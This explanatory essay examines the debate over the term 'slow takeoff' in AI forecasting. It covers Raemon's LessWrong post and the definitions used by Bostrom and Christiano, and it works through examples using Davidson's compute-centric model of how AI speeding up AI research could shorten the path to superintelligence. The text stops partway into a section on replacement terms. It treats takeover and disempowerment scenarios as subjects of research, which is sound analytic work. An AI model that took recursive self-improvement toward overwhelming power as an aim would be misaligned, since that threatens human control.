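# Raemon's case against the term "slow takeoff"

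## What is an AI takeoff, and how did "slow" come to mean gradual?

In AI forecasting, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level or world-changing ability to far beyond it. People who expect one usually imagine a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then takes over more. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2023) supposes that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do 2%, 5% or 50%, and an AI that could do anything humans do would do all of it.

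Forecasters commonly call an AI takeoff "slow" if AI's abilities and effects build up gradually, and "fast" if they come in a jump. Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, criticized this usage in a September 2024 post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon argues that people hear "slow" as "later", when a gradual takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sudden one. "Slow" originally described how long a takeoff lasts, and only later came to describe how growth builds up.

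### Arrival, duration and shape

Someone who calls a takeoff slow could be talking about when it arrives, how long it lasts, or the shape of its growth curve. Forecasters discuss arrival in terms of timelines, which are short or long depending on how soon they expect a specified level of AI to exist. Duration is the calendar time between the start and end of the takeoff, whenever it starts. The shape of the curve depends on whether growth keeps the same form throughout or suddenly bends upward. Raemon proposed the words "smooth" and "sharp" for this contrast in 2018.

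When a takeoff happens is a separate question from how gradual it is. A reader commenting on *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* (2022) observed that it is consistent to expect a sudden takeoff next week, or a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) A takeoff can also be both smooth and very short. If some measure of AI ability doubled every month for a year, it would follow a perfect exponential curve and end the year about 4,000 times higher.

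Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) includes a forecast of how long takeoff will last that doesn't specify when it will start. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily take over a fifth of all cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than three years and 80% that it takes less than ten, and warned that the numbers were not robust.

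### Bostrom's clock

Arguments about takeoff are older than the current slow/fast vocabulary. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, held a long public debate on the subject. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) retells it. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to unimaginably superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, which people called a "hard takeoff" or "foom". Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on each other's work.

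Hanson disputed the idea that one project would outstrip the rest of the world, as Matthew Barnett points out in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). People naturally classed him as "slow", but the word already fitted badly, because he also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a takeoff as the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. In the strong version, the endpoint is an intellect vastly beyond the combined abilities of present-day humanity. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long this passage takes in clock time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, gives the same lengths.

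The same notes set out the small model behind Bostrom's expectations:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom modeled the rate of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. He reasoned that once AI reaches human level, it will attract money and attention, so optimization power will grow. It will grow faster still after a later "crossover", when the system itself supplies most of the effort. Recalcitrance is likely to fall. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though a slow one remained possible.

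The categories had a practical purpose. Governments would have time to respond, and engineers to test systems of steadily increasing power, in a takeoff that lasted decades but not in one that lasted an afternoon. "Slow" here has its ordinary English meaning of taking a long time, regardless of when the takeoff starts.

Bostrom's endpoints are hard to define precisely. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery terms and prefers to define takeoff speed by AI's effects on the outside world. The best-known definition of that kind came four years after Bostrom's book.

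### Christiano's doublings

*Takeoff speeds*, an essay the AI researcher Paul Christiano published on his blog *The Sideways View* on 24 February 2018, contrasts two ways AGI might develop. In one, which he labelled fast takeoff, a small group makes a breakthrough. In the other, progress accelerates continuously across the economy. Christiano thought the second more likely. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world. The claim about impact is more contentious than the claim about order, since a machine that almost works is sometimes worth almost nothing.

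Christiano then gave slow takeoff a testable definition. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if the shorter doubling comes first.

An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and Alexander puts the world economy's present doubling time at about 25. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, doubling in four requires about 19%, doubling in two about 41%, and doubling in one 100%. So Christiano is claiming that the world will spend several years growing at about six times its present rate before growth becomes far faster. In the fast scenario, as he described it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

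The word "complete" matters because the definition has content only if the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, as long as output never falls, any one-year doubling would automatically satisfy the test, because output would also have at least doubled over the four years ending with that year. One reader in 2018 at first read the definition without this requirement and found it true by definition.

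Bostrom's categories depend on how long the transition lasts, while Christiano's depend on whether an intermediate stage of growth comes before the extreme stage. "Slow" thus went from meaning long to meaning gradual. For example, an economy could double over four years, double again in the fifth and be unrecognisable by the seventh. Christiano would call that a slow takeoff, but Bostrom would call a transition of a few years moderate. The decades-long transitions that Bostrom called slow hardly come into the argument.

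Barnett adds that some people belong in neither camp because they doubt that world output will ever double in a single year. He calls this position "no takeoff". An outsider would perhaps most naturally guess that believers in slow takeoff hold this view.

Christiano anticipated this misunderstanding. He thought it was backwards to assume that believers in a slow takeoff expected AI to matter less or to transform society later. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which Yudkowsky goes through the essay almost line by line, quotes the passage under its heading, "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano argues there that the two sides disagree mainly about what happens *before* superintelligence. On the slow view, weaker systems are already remaking the economy by then, while on the fast view they have made no comparable difference. A slow takeoff therefore means that AI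 has "a larger impact on the world, sooner", a phrasing Yudkowsky called disingenuous.

Readers of Christiano's essay noticed a problem with its vocabulary within the year. One told him that "slow takeoff" was a somewhat misleading name for his scenario, because it suggested science fiction in which human-level robots have existed for decades, if not centuries, and society has had plenty of time to adapt. Christiano was describing a few years of very rapid change, in which people who had not prepared could easily mishandle it. Another reader admitted to having previously equated "slow takeoff" with a view that underrated how far AI could go. Two comments are thin evidence about how people in general understand the phrase, but both came from people who cared enough about the subject to read a long essay on it.

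### Gradual in what?

The doubling test has a different weakness that a new label wouldn't fix. It measures economic output, but most people want to know about the capability of AI systems, and one can grow gradually while the other jumps.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* (2023) makes the case by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part grows smoothly and exponentially, it stays too small to show up in the total for years. Then it catches up with the rest of the economy and, very soon afterwards, dwarfs it. Engineers would see steady technological progress, while an economist watching world output would see almost no change and then a very steep rise. By Christiano's test this could count as a fast takeoff, even though the technology improved continuously.

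Alexander has a cruder illustration of why a steady process can feel sudden. Imagine that an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, society changes completely. Regulation can widen the gap between what AI can do and what it adds to output. Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because the car needs government approval.

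Christiano, who wrote the test, replied to the 2023 post in its comments with some arithmetic. He assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The table shows the results, with human output held at 100 for simplicity.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
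| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling comes in year 5, when AI output rises from the same level as human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, total output rose from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling. In reality, human output would have grown too, and growth of 3% a year would carry the total well past double. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI output was only about 1% of human output four years before it caught up.

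So the objection does not invalidate the test, but a modestly higher growth rate would change the result. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only half as much as humans do, with the total at 150. Four years earlier the total was barely above 100. Even with ordinary human growth added, output has not doubled over those four years, so the same kind of smooth exponential counts as fast. On this simple model, takeoff is slow if AI output grows less than about threefold a year and fast if it grows more. Christiano thought that in 2023 it was growing faster than that.

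He also gave reasons to expect the real economy to change more gradually than the model. Humans and AI systems complement each other to some extent, so early AI adds more than its own output would suggest. Computers and large training runs take time and money, and doubling the supply of researchers does not double the research. The surge of investment that drove AI's growth might also level off. On the other hand, much of the AI labour might go into AI research itself, speeding up progress while AI was still a small part of the economy. After weighing these, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own test at 40–50%, up from 30% when he wrote the essay, with most of that probability in cases close to the boundary. He granted that some ways of valuing output would probably give a fast takeoff and others a slow one. This is a substantial concession, because the definition's attraction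 was that history could settle which kind of takeoff had happened.

The obvious fix is to apply the same test to capabilities, as *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* does. In that version, takeoff is gradual if, for some measure of AI capability, a complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. But the result then depends on the measure. Alexander's imaginary AI, whose IQ triples every year from the beginning, doubles in under eight months and never has a four-year doubling. Its takeoff would count as sudden under this test, although its growth rate never changes.

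Cotra uses a measure closer to what people might notice. It starts from the point when AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and counts how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then make in each calendar year. On what Cotra calls the classic fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken humans centuries follow in months, weeks or days. On the view called slow takeoff, the machinery for building AI also has to be automated, so the acceleration is more gradual and shows up in the physical world earlier. Even then, it takes only years to get from automated science to a world that nobody today would recognise.

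## What did Raemon argue, and does the word really mislead?

Raemon works on the team that runs LessWrong, moderates the forum and has been one of its organizers since 2011. The September 2024 post is short and irritated in tone, and its several claims need separate treatment.

Raemon argues that "slow" does not ordinarily mean smooth or continuous. Raemon also "weakly" expects that, on average, a smooth takeoff would come sooner than a sharp one, because AI already in use helps to build the next AI. Raemon thinks the term has wasted a great deal of time on LessWrong, where people argue past each other, and that policymakers who pick it up will confuse how smooth a takeoff is with how far off it is. Raemon therefore asks people to stop using it.

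Raemon's request depends less on the claim about AI than it might seem. Even if gradual and sudden takeoffs were equally likely to come early, people who hear "slow" as "late" would still form a belief about dates that the speaker didn't mean to express.

### A quarrel over a title

Raemon wrote the post on the same day as an argument in the comments under another post, *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*. "COT" stands for chain of thought, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. That post argued that developers can preview a future model by giving the current one a hundred times more computing power to think with, so they don't have to encounter all its new abilities at once.

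A reader asked whether the title should have said "smoother", since the technique surely brings AGI closer. The author replied that "for historical reasons" a slow takeoff is one in which AI passes from sub-human to superhuman ability over months or years, and a fast one takes hours or days. The author added that the slow kind usually comes earlier, and that "continuous" would be a better word. (This definition matches neither Bostrom's nor Christiano's.)

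Raemon answered that the word had been confusing all along, and admitted having meant to write a post about it three years earlier. When a reader suggested changing the title, the author declined, saying that such a post might have helped three years earlier but refusing to switch alone from the language everyone else was using. This partly explains why a term survives even when the people using it prefer another.

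One participant thought the bad name did little harm. They argued that the "slow" side had largely won the debate, so the name affected only "us nerds arguing on LessWrong", and that Raemon was greatly overestimating the public's interest in how LessWrong posts name things. Raemon agreed about most of the public, but bet that at least some influential people read LessWrong, or papers that borrow its vocabulary, and would end up confused in a way that mattered. Raemon also thought that remembering a new word takes an author very little effort, while each post that uses the old one places a greater burden on its readers.

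The response to the remark that "slow" had won illustrates the problem. Another commenter was willing to bet, at two to one, that Christiano's central prediction would fail, and expected much faster growth to arrive before the world economy had doubled even once. Both could have been right, because the first commenter was thinking of AI that already helps with AI research and the second was thinking of world output.

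### Who has misread it?

Much of the evidence is Raemon's own misreading of the term, which lasted for years. Raemon thought a slow takeoff was one that "takes longer calendar time", which Raemon says people now call long timelines. The other reading, a smoother takeoff, first occurred to Raemon during a 2018 discussion of Christiano's arguments. Raemon points out that Christiano expected takeoff to be both smoother and later. A listener who confuses these two views may go a long time without being corrected if the best-known user of the phrase holds both.

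Raemon partly repeats the old mistake while explaining it, by confusing duration with timelines. A commenter on the 2024 post worried about this, writing that different words won't help much if people are confused about the underlying concepts.

A misunderstanding from 2023 supports that worry. While reading *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Raemon kept taking "slow, continuous takeoff" to mean a continuous takeoff with long timelines, which contradicts the start of the title. Raemon asked why the authors hadn't just written "continuous". One of them answered that they cared about both how long the takeoff lasts and how smoothly capabilities rise during it, as separate questions.

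This made matters worse at first, because Raemon had read "short timelines" as meaning the speed of the takeoff. The two eventually agreed that they were discussing three quantities: the time from now until takeoff finishes, the time from its start to overwhelming superintelligence, and the smoothness of the climb. Raemon apologized for the tone of the complaint and recommended spelling out the quantities in words. Raemon guessed that the mistake would be common among other readers, but allowed that it might be a personal one.

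That post used "slow" in its ordinary sense of taking a long time and had a separate word for smoothness, but Raemon still took "slow" to mean "late". This is decent evidence that "slow takeoff" suggests a distant date, but it doesn't show that using "slow" to mean smooth causes the confusion. Another reader of the same post drew the opposite conclusion, saying its graph was wrong because a slow takeoff implies *shorter* timelines.

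Others had complained about the word before Raemon's post. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reports that Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer, and offers the review as penance for having used it. He compares the forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but still too steep to ski. Their main worry, a little different from Raemon's, was that "slow" gives the wrong idea of how long people will have once takeoff starts, since Davidson forecasts that it will take about three years.

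Christiano's line about a larger impact "sooner" led to at least one good example of wasted debate. Yudkowsky (2021) objected that people with slow-takeoff views usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from the present, and that it comes "earlier" only relative to the moment when superintelligence is within reach. No change of vocabulary would settle the underlying disagreement about AI, but some of the friction is over what "sooner" is counted from.

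All these cases come from people who were already reading about AI takeoff, most of them on one forum. They show that careful readers can get the term wrong, but not how often that happens. People who understood the phrase the first time had no reason to write in.

### Doesn't "fast" just mean steep?

Some commenters on the 2024 post thought there was nothing to fix. One was surprised that anybody confused timelines with takeoff speeds.

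Another commenter defended the old usage as plain English. Raemon's post included a graph of several growth curves, and the commenter found it obvious that the red curve was slower than the blue one because it was less steep. The purple curve came later than the red one, but that didn't make it slower. If you could drive from Los Angeles to New York starting on Monday, or fly there on Friday, it would be strange to call flying slower because it gets you there later. But the commenter acknowledged that when people say the pizza will get here faster if we order it now, they mean sooner.

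In the reply, which used the same journey, a friend calls and asks how soon you can be in New York. You answer that the fastest flight gets there at 5 p.m. and the slowest at 2 p.m. Your friend will be baffled, because they asked about arrival time and you ranked the flights by airspeed. Conversations about AI timelines usually start from the question of how soon AI will happen, so listeners reasonably take "fast" to mean soon.

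The objector accepted this for cases where somebody has explicitly asked "how soon", but offered a counterexample. If you are taking an ice cream cake to a party and don't want it to melt, it makes perfect sense to say that the train is faster than driving, even if driving would get you there at 2 p.m. and the train not until 5 p.m., because what matters is the time in transit. The objector thought takeoff speed was more like that. Still, they could see how someone would get confused when a discussion of timelines turned to fast and slow takeoffs, and ended up more inclined to think the terminology was bad.

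The cake is a good analogy for why anyone cares about takeoff speed. Governments and safety researchers have to cope *during* the takeoff, when an extra year may be worth more to them than an extra year beforehand. But the analogy supports Bostrom's use of "slow" better than Christiano's. A slow trip lasts a long time, whereas a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test may be over in a few years. Steepness also isn't the opposite of smoothness, since a smooth curve can be very steep.

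Raemon is right that "slow" doesn't ordinarily mean smooth, but in ordinary use it can mean "less steep", as the objector says, and that meaning describes the difference between a gradual takeoff and a sudden jump fairly well. The old usage is acceptable English, but it relies on listeners choosing the less likely of two meanings when the conversation has been about dates. A later commenter on Raemon's post, unlike Raemon, hears "fast" as a description of the curve's slope. The commenter still sided with Raemon, and took the difference between their readings as further evidence that the term was unclear.

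### Has it misled anyone in power?

Raemon predicted that if policymakers heard the slow/fast vocabulary as they started paying attention to AI, it would waste their time and lead many of them to think about strategy in the wrong terms. Raemon offered to bet money that the term would have significant real-world consequences, if somebody could turn that into a precise wager. The offer shows that Raemon was confident, but it isn't evidence that the prediction is right. Such a bet would also be hard to settle, because officials who misunderstand a phrase rarely leave a record of it.

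By then, people outside the forum were certainly using the vocabulary. On 24 February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who thanks Christiano, among others, for reviewing drafts. The Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, carries the text as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman sets out a two-by-two grid in which AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He writes that many at OpenAI think the safest quadrant is "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

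Anyone who reads that whole passage is unlikely to take "slow" to mean "late", because timing is a separate axis there. It is less clear whether "slow" means long-lasting or smooth. Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI prefers a gradual transition to a sudden one because a gradual one gives people and institutions time to understand and regulate the technology. The company also expects even a transition that starts slowly to go pretty quickly in its final stages. The 2023 post that Raemon misread was two outsiders' attempt to reconstruct this strategy. They noticed that Altman usually wrote just "slow takeoff", and had to guess that he also meant a continuous one.

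Their reconstruction shows why a misreading would matter. They agreed that, in the abstract, a slow takeoff that came late would be safer still. The case for short timelines was that a slow takeoff is *more likely* if AGI comes soon. Only a few companies are at the frontier now, which makes coordination easier, and there is less "compute overhang", meaning spare computing power that developers could suddenly use to build much stronger AI. Time during the takeoff is also more useful than time before it, since researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to what they see. A legislator who heard only that OpenAI favored a slow takeoff might conclude that the company wanted to delay AGI, when its stated reasoning favored reaching AGI sooner.

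That legislator is imaginary, and there seems to be no documented case of an official or journalist taking "slow takeoff" to mean that AI will arrive late.

The nearest case involves the word "rapid" rather than "slow". In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, announced on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his reasons. He said the pessimists had assumed a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves the others far behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models were clustering around similar scores and companies kept leapfrogging each other. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), in the business magazine Fortune, repeats the phrase and also describes a takeoff "to" AGI.

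Forecasters usually expect takeoff to *start* at about AGI. Those who predict a fast takeoff expect it once AI can do AI research largely by itself, so close competition before that point is weak evidence against them. Sacks may only have been writing loosely, since he goes on to mention a "godlike superintelligence", which is the usual endpoint of a takeoff. If he was wrong about when takeoff begins, calling it "sharp" instead of "rapid" would not have prevented the mistake.

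A different misunderstanding looks more likely in practice. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Cowen (2025) guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point. He is optimistic about the models themselves but expects delays from other sources, such as government-subsidized sectors that adopt AI late and use it badly, and regulators who won't approve drugs any faster however many AI discovers. He notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread.

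If growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5%, the economy doubles in 28 years instead of 35. In Christiano's slow takeoff, it doubles in four. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, also uses "slow" for a transformation that takes only years, and suspects that most people who doubt AI's extreme risks expect no takeoff at all. An official who read both Cowen and Cotra would find Cowen using "slow" for a future in which most people notice little change from one year to the next, and Cotra using it for one in which the world is transformed within a decade. An official who confused the two would misjudge how much AI changes, which is different from the mistake Raemon predicted, about when it arrives.

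## Would a gradual takeoff really arrive sooner than a sudden one?

Raemon expects a gradual takeoff to arrive sooner than a sudden one because AI helps to build AI. In a gradual takeoff, each generation of systems is useful enough to speed up work on the next, so research accelerates for years before anyone reaches AGI. In a sudden takeoff, as Raemon describes it, developers don't seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end, so human researchers do nearly all the work before then at a human pace.

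*For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* adds two indirect ways that useful early systems speed up AI research. They attract money, talent and computing power to the field, and by taking over other jobs they free more people to work on AI. The post also suggests plotting the speed of AI research against time, so that the area under the curve is the amount of research done. If AGI takes the same amount of research whether takeoff is gradual or sudden, the two areas must be equal, so the sudden takeoff, which has the lower curve, needs more time to reach AGI.

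### Twenty units of research

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose AGI takes 20 units of research, and humans alone complete one unit a year. In the gradual world, AI doubles the pace after every four units, from 1 unit a year to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. In the sudden world, AI doesn't help with the first 16 units, then raises the pace to 16 units a year at once. In the last column of the table, that jump comes after only four units.

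| Units of research | Years, gradual | Years, late jump | Years, early jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Next 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Next 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Next 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Last 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 7.75 | 16.25 | 5 |

If takeoff starts when AI first speeds up research, the gradual takeoff lasts 3.75 years, fifteen times as long as the late jump's three months, but it still reaches AGI eight and a half years earlier. Raemon has this situation in mind when objecting to calling the gradual takeoff "slow".

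The early jump reverses the order. That world finishes in five years, and its takeoff lasts one. With these numbers, the sudden world finishes first whenever the jump comes before about the seventh unit of research. The pace after the jump hardly changes this threshold, since even if AI completed all the remaining research instantly, the jump would have to come before 7.75 units. The order depends mainly on how much research humans have to do unaided before the jump, which the word "sudden" doesn't specify.

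### Alexander's cliff

Alexander made a stronger version of the claim in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. He drew one curve of AI progress that steepens gradually, and another that climbs at a constant rate until it jumps suddenly, when a single key insight might turn weak systems into human-level ones. On the same graph, the gradual curve is higher at every point. He concluded that, in some sense, a "slow" takeoff will necessarily be faster than a "fast" one.

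In a footnote, Raemon asks whether the gradual takeoff arrives sooner only because of where he placed the sudden jump. He answers that if there is a sudden jump at some point, people will reach it sooner with AI gradually improving itself than with humans doing the research alone.

That answer is right. In the example, if the cliff comes after unit 16, humans take 16 years to reach it unaided, but 7.5 with the gradual world's help. However, the footnote compares two worlds that both contain a cliff, while the graph compares a world with a cliff to one without. In the graph's comparison, the position of the cliff does matter, as the early jump shows, so "necessarily" is too strong.

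The footnote also raises a problem for Raemon's argument, because once AI is speeding up research, a further leap can only bring AGI closer. Suppose research in the gradual world jumps to 16 units a year once eight units are done. It then finishes in 6.75 years instead of 7.75. Davidson noted in January 2023 that AI was already helping with AI research, and it does far more of that work now. For the same amount of remaining research, steady acceleration from here plus a leap would therefore reach AGI sooner than steady acceleration alone. Raemon's argument applies to a sudden takeoff in which AI has been of little use beforehand, which has become less plausible.

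### How much is early help worth?

The model Alexander was reviewing, which Davidson built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quantifies the feedback. It ranks AI systems by "effective compute", the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all tasks than one that can do a fifth of them, and on how quickly developers cross that gap.

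Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give the length of takeoff in three cases. In the middle case, the full system needs about 3,000 times as much effective compute, and effective compute grows about twentyfold a year, so takeoff lasts about three years. In the aggressive case, the gap is tenfold and annual growth is a hundredfold, so takeoff lasts half a year. In the conservative case, the gap is a factor of 100 million and annual growth is about threefold, so takeoff lasts sixteen years.

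Effective compute had already been growing about tenfold a year over the previous decade. In the middle case, AI's help roughly doubles the rate at which computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, but spending grows more slowly than before, which offsets part of the gain. Davidson separately estimates that by the time AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 on conservative assumptions, or 1.8 on somewhat aggressive ones. The effect grows as AI takes over more of the work, and in simulations this feedback shortens the remaining time to full automation by a factor of about two and a half.

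So early help also shortens the takeoff itself. A gradual takeoff still lasts longer than a sudden one because it starts much earlier.

In the version that Alexander reviewed in 2023, significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year of the end of the three-year takeoff. The model's date for human-level AI was 2043. One of its assumptions was that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, which Alexander already found far too conservative. When he tried other settings, the dates changed easily, but he struggled to find plausible values that eliminated the explosive growth. The model is therefore better evidence about how AI progress accelerates than about when it will do so.

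Davidson's most useful result for Raemon's claim is that, for a given difficulty of AGI, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years, so takeoff starts five years later. When AGI's difficulty is fixed, a shorter takeoff means that AI capable of a fifth of the work is nearly as hard to build as AGI itself, so researchers wait longer for AI that can help them.

This supports Raemon, but it concerns how *long* a takeoff lasts, and Raemon was writing about how *smooth* it is. The model assumes that capabilities improve continuously, so both the longer and the shorter takeoffs in Davidson's comparison are smooth. (Davidson tentatively gave about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity around the human level, meaning a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress.)

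A commenter on Raemon's post described a takeoff that is smooth and short but comes late. Suppose superintelligence needs an enormous training run, and the first AI able to transform the world needs a run about a third as large. Developers could scale up steadily for decades and then pass both milestones within a year. Progress would be smooth, but earlier AI would have done little to speed it up. The speedup comes from having useful AI long before AGI, which smooth progress doesn't guarantee.

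Assumptions about early help can move a forecast by years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the group that made the *AI 2027* forecasts, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The group attributed a significant part of the change to expecting smaller speedups in AI research before that milestone. The change shows that the forecast depends heavily on early help, but because those speedups were estimates, it doesn't show how large that help is.

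### Does the finish line stay put?

All these comparisons hold the difficulty of AGI fixed. Yudkowsky objected to that in the 2021 transcript with Christiano, as part of his complaint about the word "sooner". He argued that the date when superintelligence comes within reach isn't fixed, because it depends on what you believe about how intelligence scales. On the graph he considered correct, the slow-takeoff line starts to rise a little before the fast-takeoff line peaks, then climbs gradually and peaks later.

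This rests on Yudkowsky's view that an AI system with 95% of a later system's technology may have less than 10% of its impact. He argues that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He infers that a small change in design can sometimes bring a huge gain in general ability. If AI researchers find such a change soon, the result will look like the early jump in the example, and weaker systems won't have had time to transform the economy.

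Christiano and Raemon imagine a single world and vary how much early AI helps in it. Yudkowsky compares the forecasts of two groups who also disagree about how hard AGI is to build. Early help could therefore bring AGI closer even if the people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect AGI later.

Davidson's post contains both patterns. Besides the trade of two years for three, Davidson argues that the easier AGI is to develop, the faster takeoff will be, because there is less room for a wide gap between partial and full automation. Davidson's central estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations. Lowering that to 10^31 raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year from about 25% to 40%, and of one shorter than three years from 50% to 70%. Someone who doesn't know how hard AGI is should therefore expect early arrival and a short takeoff to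 be somewhat correlated.

Even if AGI is equally difficult in the gradual and sudden worlds, the answer depends on what else stays the same. A commenter on *For every choice of AGI difficulty* showed this with two made-up cases. In the first, AGI would arrive in year 20 in both worlds if early AI gave no help. With that help, it arrives in year 10 in the gradual world, so the gradual takeoff comes sooner.

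In the second case, a system half as difficult as AGI would come in year 20 in both worlds. AGI follows immediately in the sudden world, but would take until year 30 in the gradual world without early help. With that help, it arrives in year 25, still five years later than in the sudden world. The commenter chose the sizes of these effects, so the example shows only that either kind of takeoff could arrive first.

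Another reader of that post asked whether "all else being equal" meant the same total research effort, the same human effort or the same rules for deciding where money goes. Someone else pointed out that gradual progress can't shorten timelines by drawing in more investment if the field already has all the resources it can use.

A third reader proposed a safer claim, that for any given difficulty, faster growth before takeoff means shorter timelines. This is obviously true. Somebody replied that the original claim had sounded deep only because it shifted between a trivial claim and a doubtful one. That criticism is partly right, but an obvious point can still be worth making to someone who thinks "slow takeoff" means takeoff won't happen until the 2080s.

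### Time for the economy to double

Under Christiano's doubling test, a takeoff that arrives sooner can be less likely to be gradual. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* noted that the traditional definition of a slow takeoff is remarkably fast, and said that one seemed to be under way. A commenter disagreed, expecting a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, and had become more confident of this as recent progress made timelines look shorter. A slow takeoff requires powerful systems short of superintelligence to spread through the economy for long enough to double it, and there isn't much time for that if superintelligence is only a few years away.

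Suppose superintelligence arrives three years from now and world output doubles during the following year. To pass Christiano's test, output must also double in the four years before superintelligence arrives, and one of those years has already passed. If output grew 3% in that year, it must grow about 25% a year for the next three years. If superintelligence were twenty years away, the economy would have plenty of time to speed up first.

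A reader of *For every choice of AGI difficulty* suggested that when progress is quick, a company has little reason to stop and build products around a model it will soon replace. Slower progress would keep each model current for longer, making it more worth selling. If so, the economy could grow less before superintelligence if AI greatly speeds up AI research than if it doesn't.

Davidson considered something similar, and gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when systems able to disempower humanity first appeared. The reasons included slow adoption elsewhere in the economy and AI companies prioritizing improvements to their best systems over deploying them.

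This is consistent with Raemon's mechanism, which concerns AI's effect on research. But it means that a takeoff can be gradual in the laboratory, arrive early because of that, and still count as fast by Christiano's test, the best-known definition. Anyone who uses that test and says "slow takeoff comes sooner" is probably wrong about the next few years, because the sooner superintelligence comes, the less likely the takeoff is to qualify as slow.

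Raemon's claim holds if the amount of research left to do and the location of any leap are fixed. AI that helps early then brings AGI sooner than AI that helps only at the end. The broader expectation that smooth takeoffs come sooner on average needs a further assumption about where the leaps lie and how hard AGI is, which Raemon doesn't supply. But the post's title says only "maybe even faster", which is true.

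## Which replacement terms have been proposed, and what has been used since?

Raemon first suggested "smooth" and "sharp" in 2018, in a LessWrong discussion of Christiano's essay. Raemon had listed three abilities that might set off a takeoff if one system had them all: pursuing goals in general, learning whatever it needs to learn, and designing AGI. Christiano didn't see why the ability to learn should arrive all at once, when systems could get better at it over time. Raemon replied that the relevant contrast was between a smooth takeoff and a sharp one, in which the shape of the curve changes at some point.

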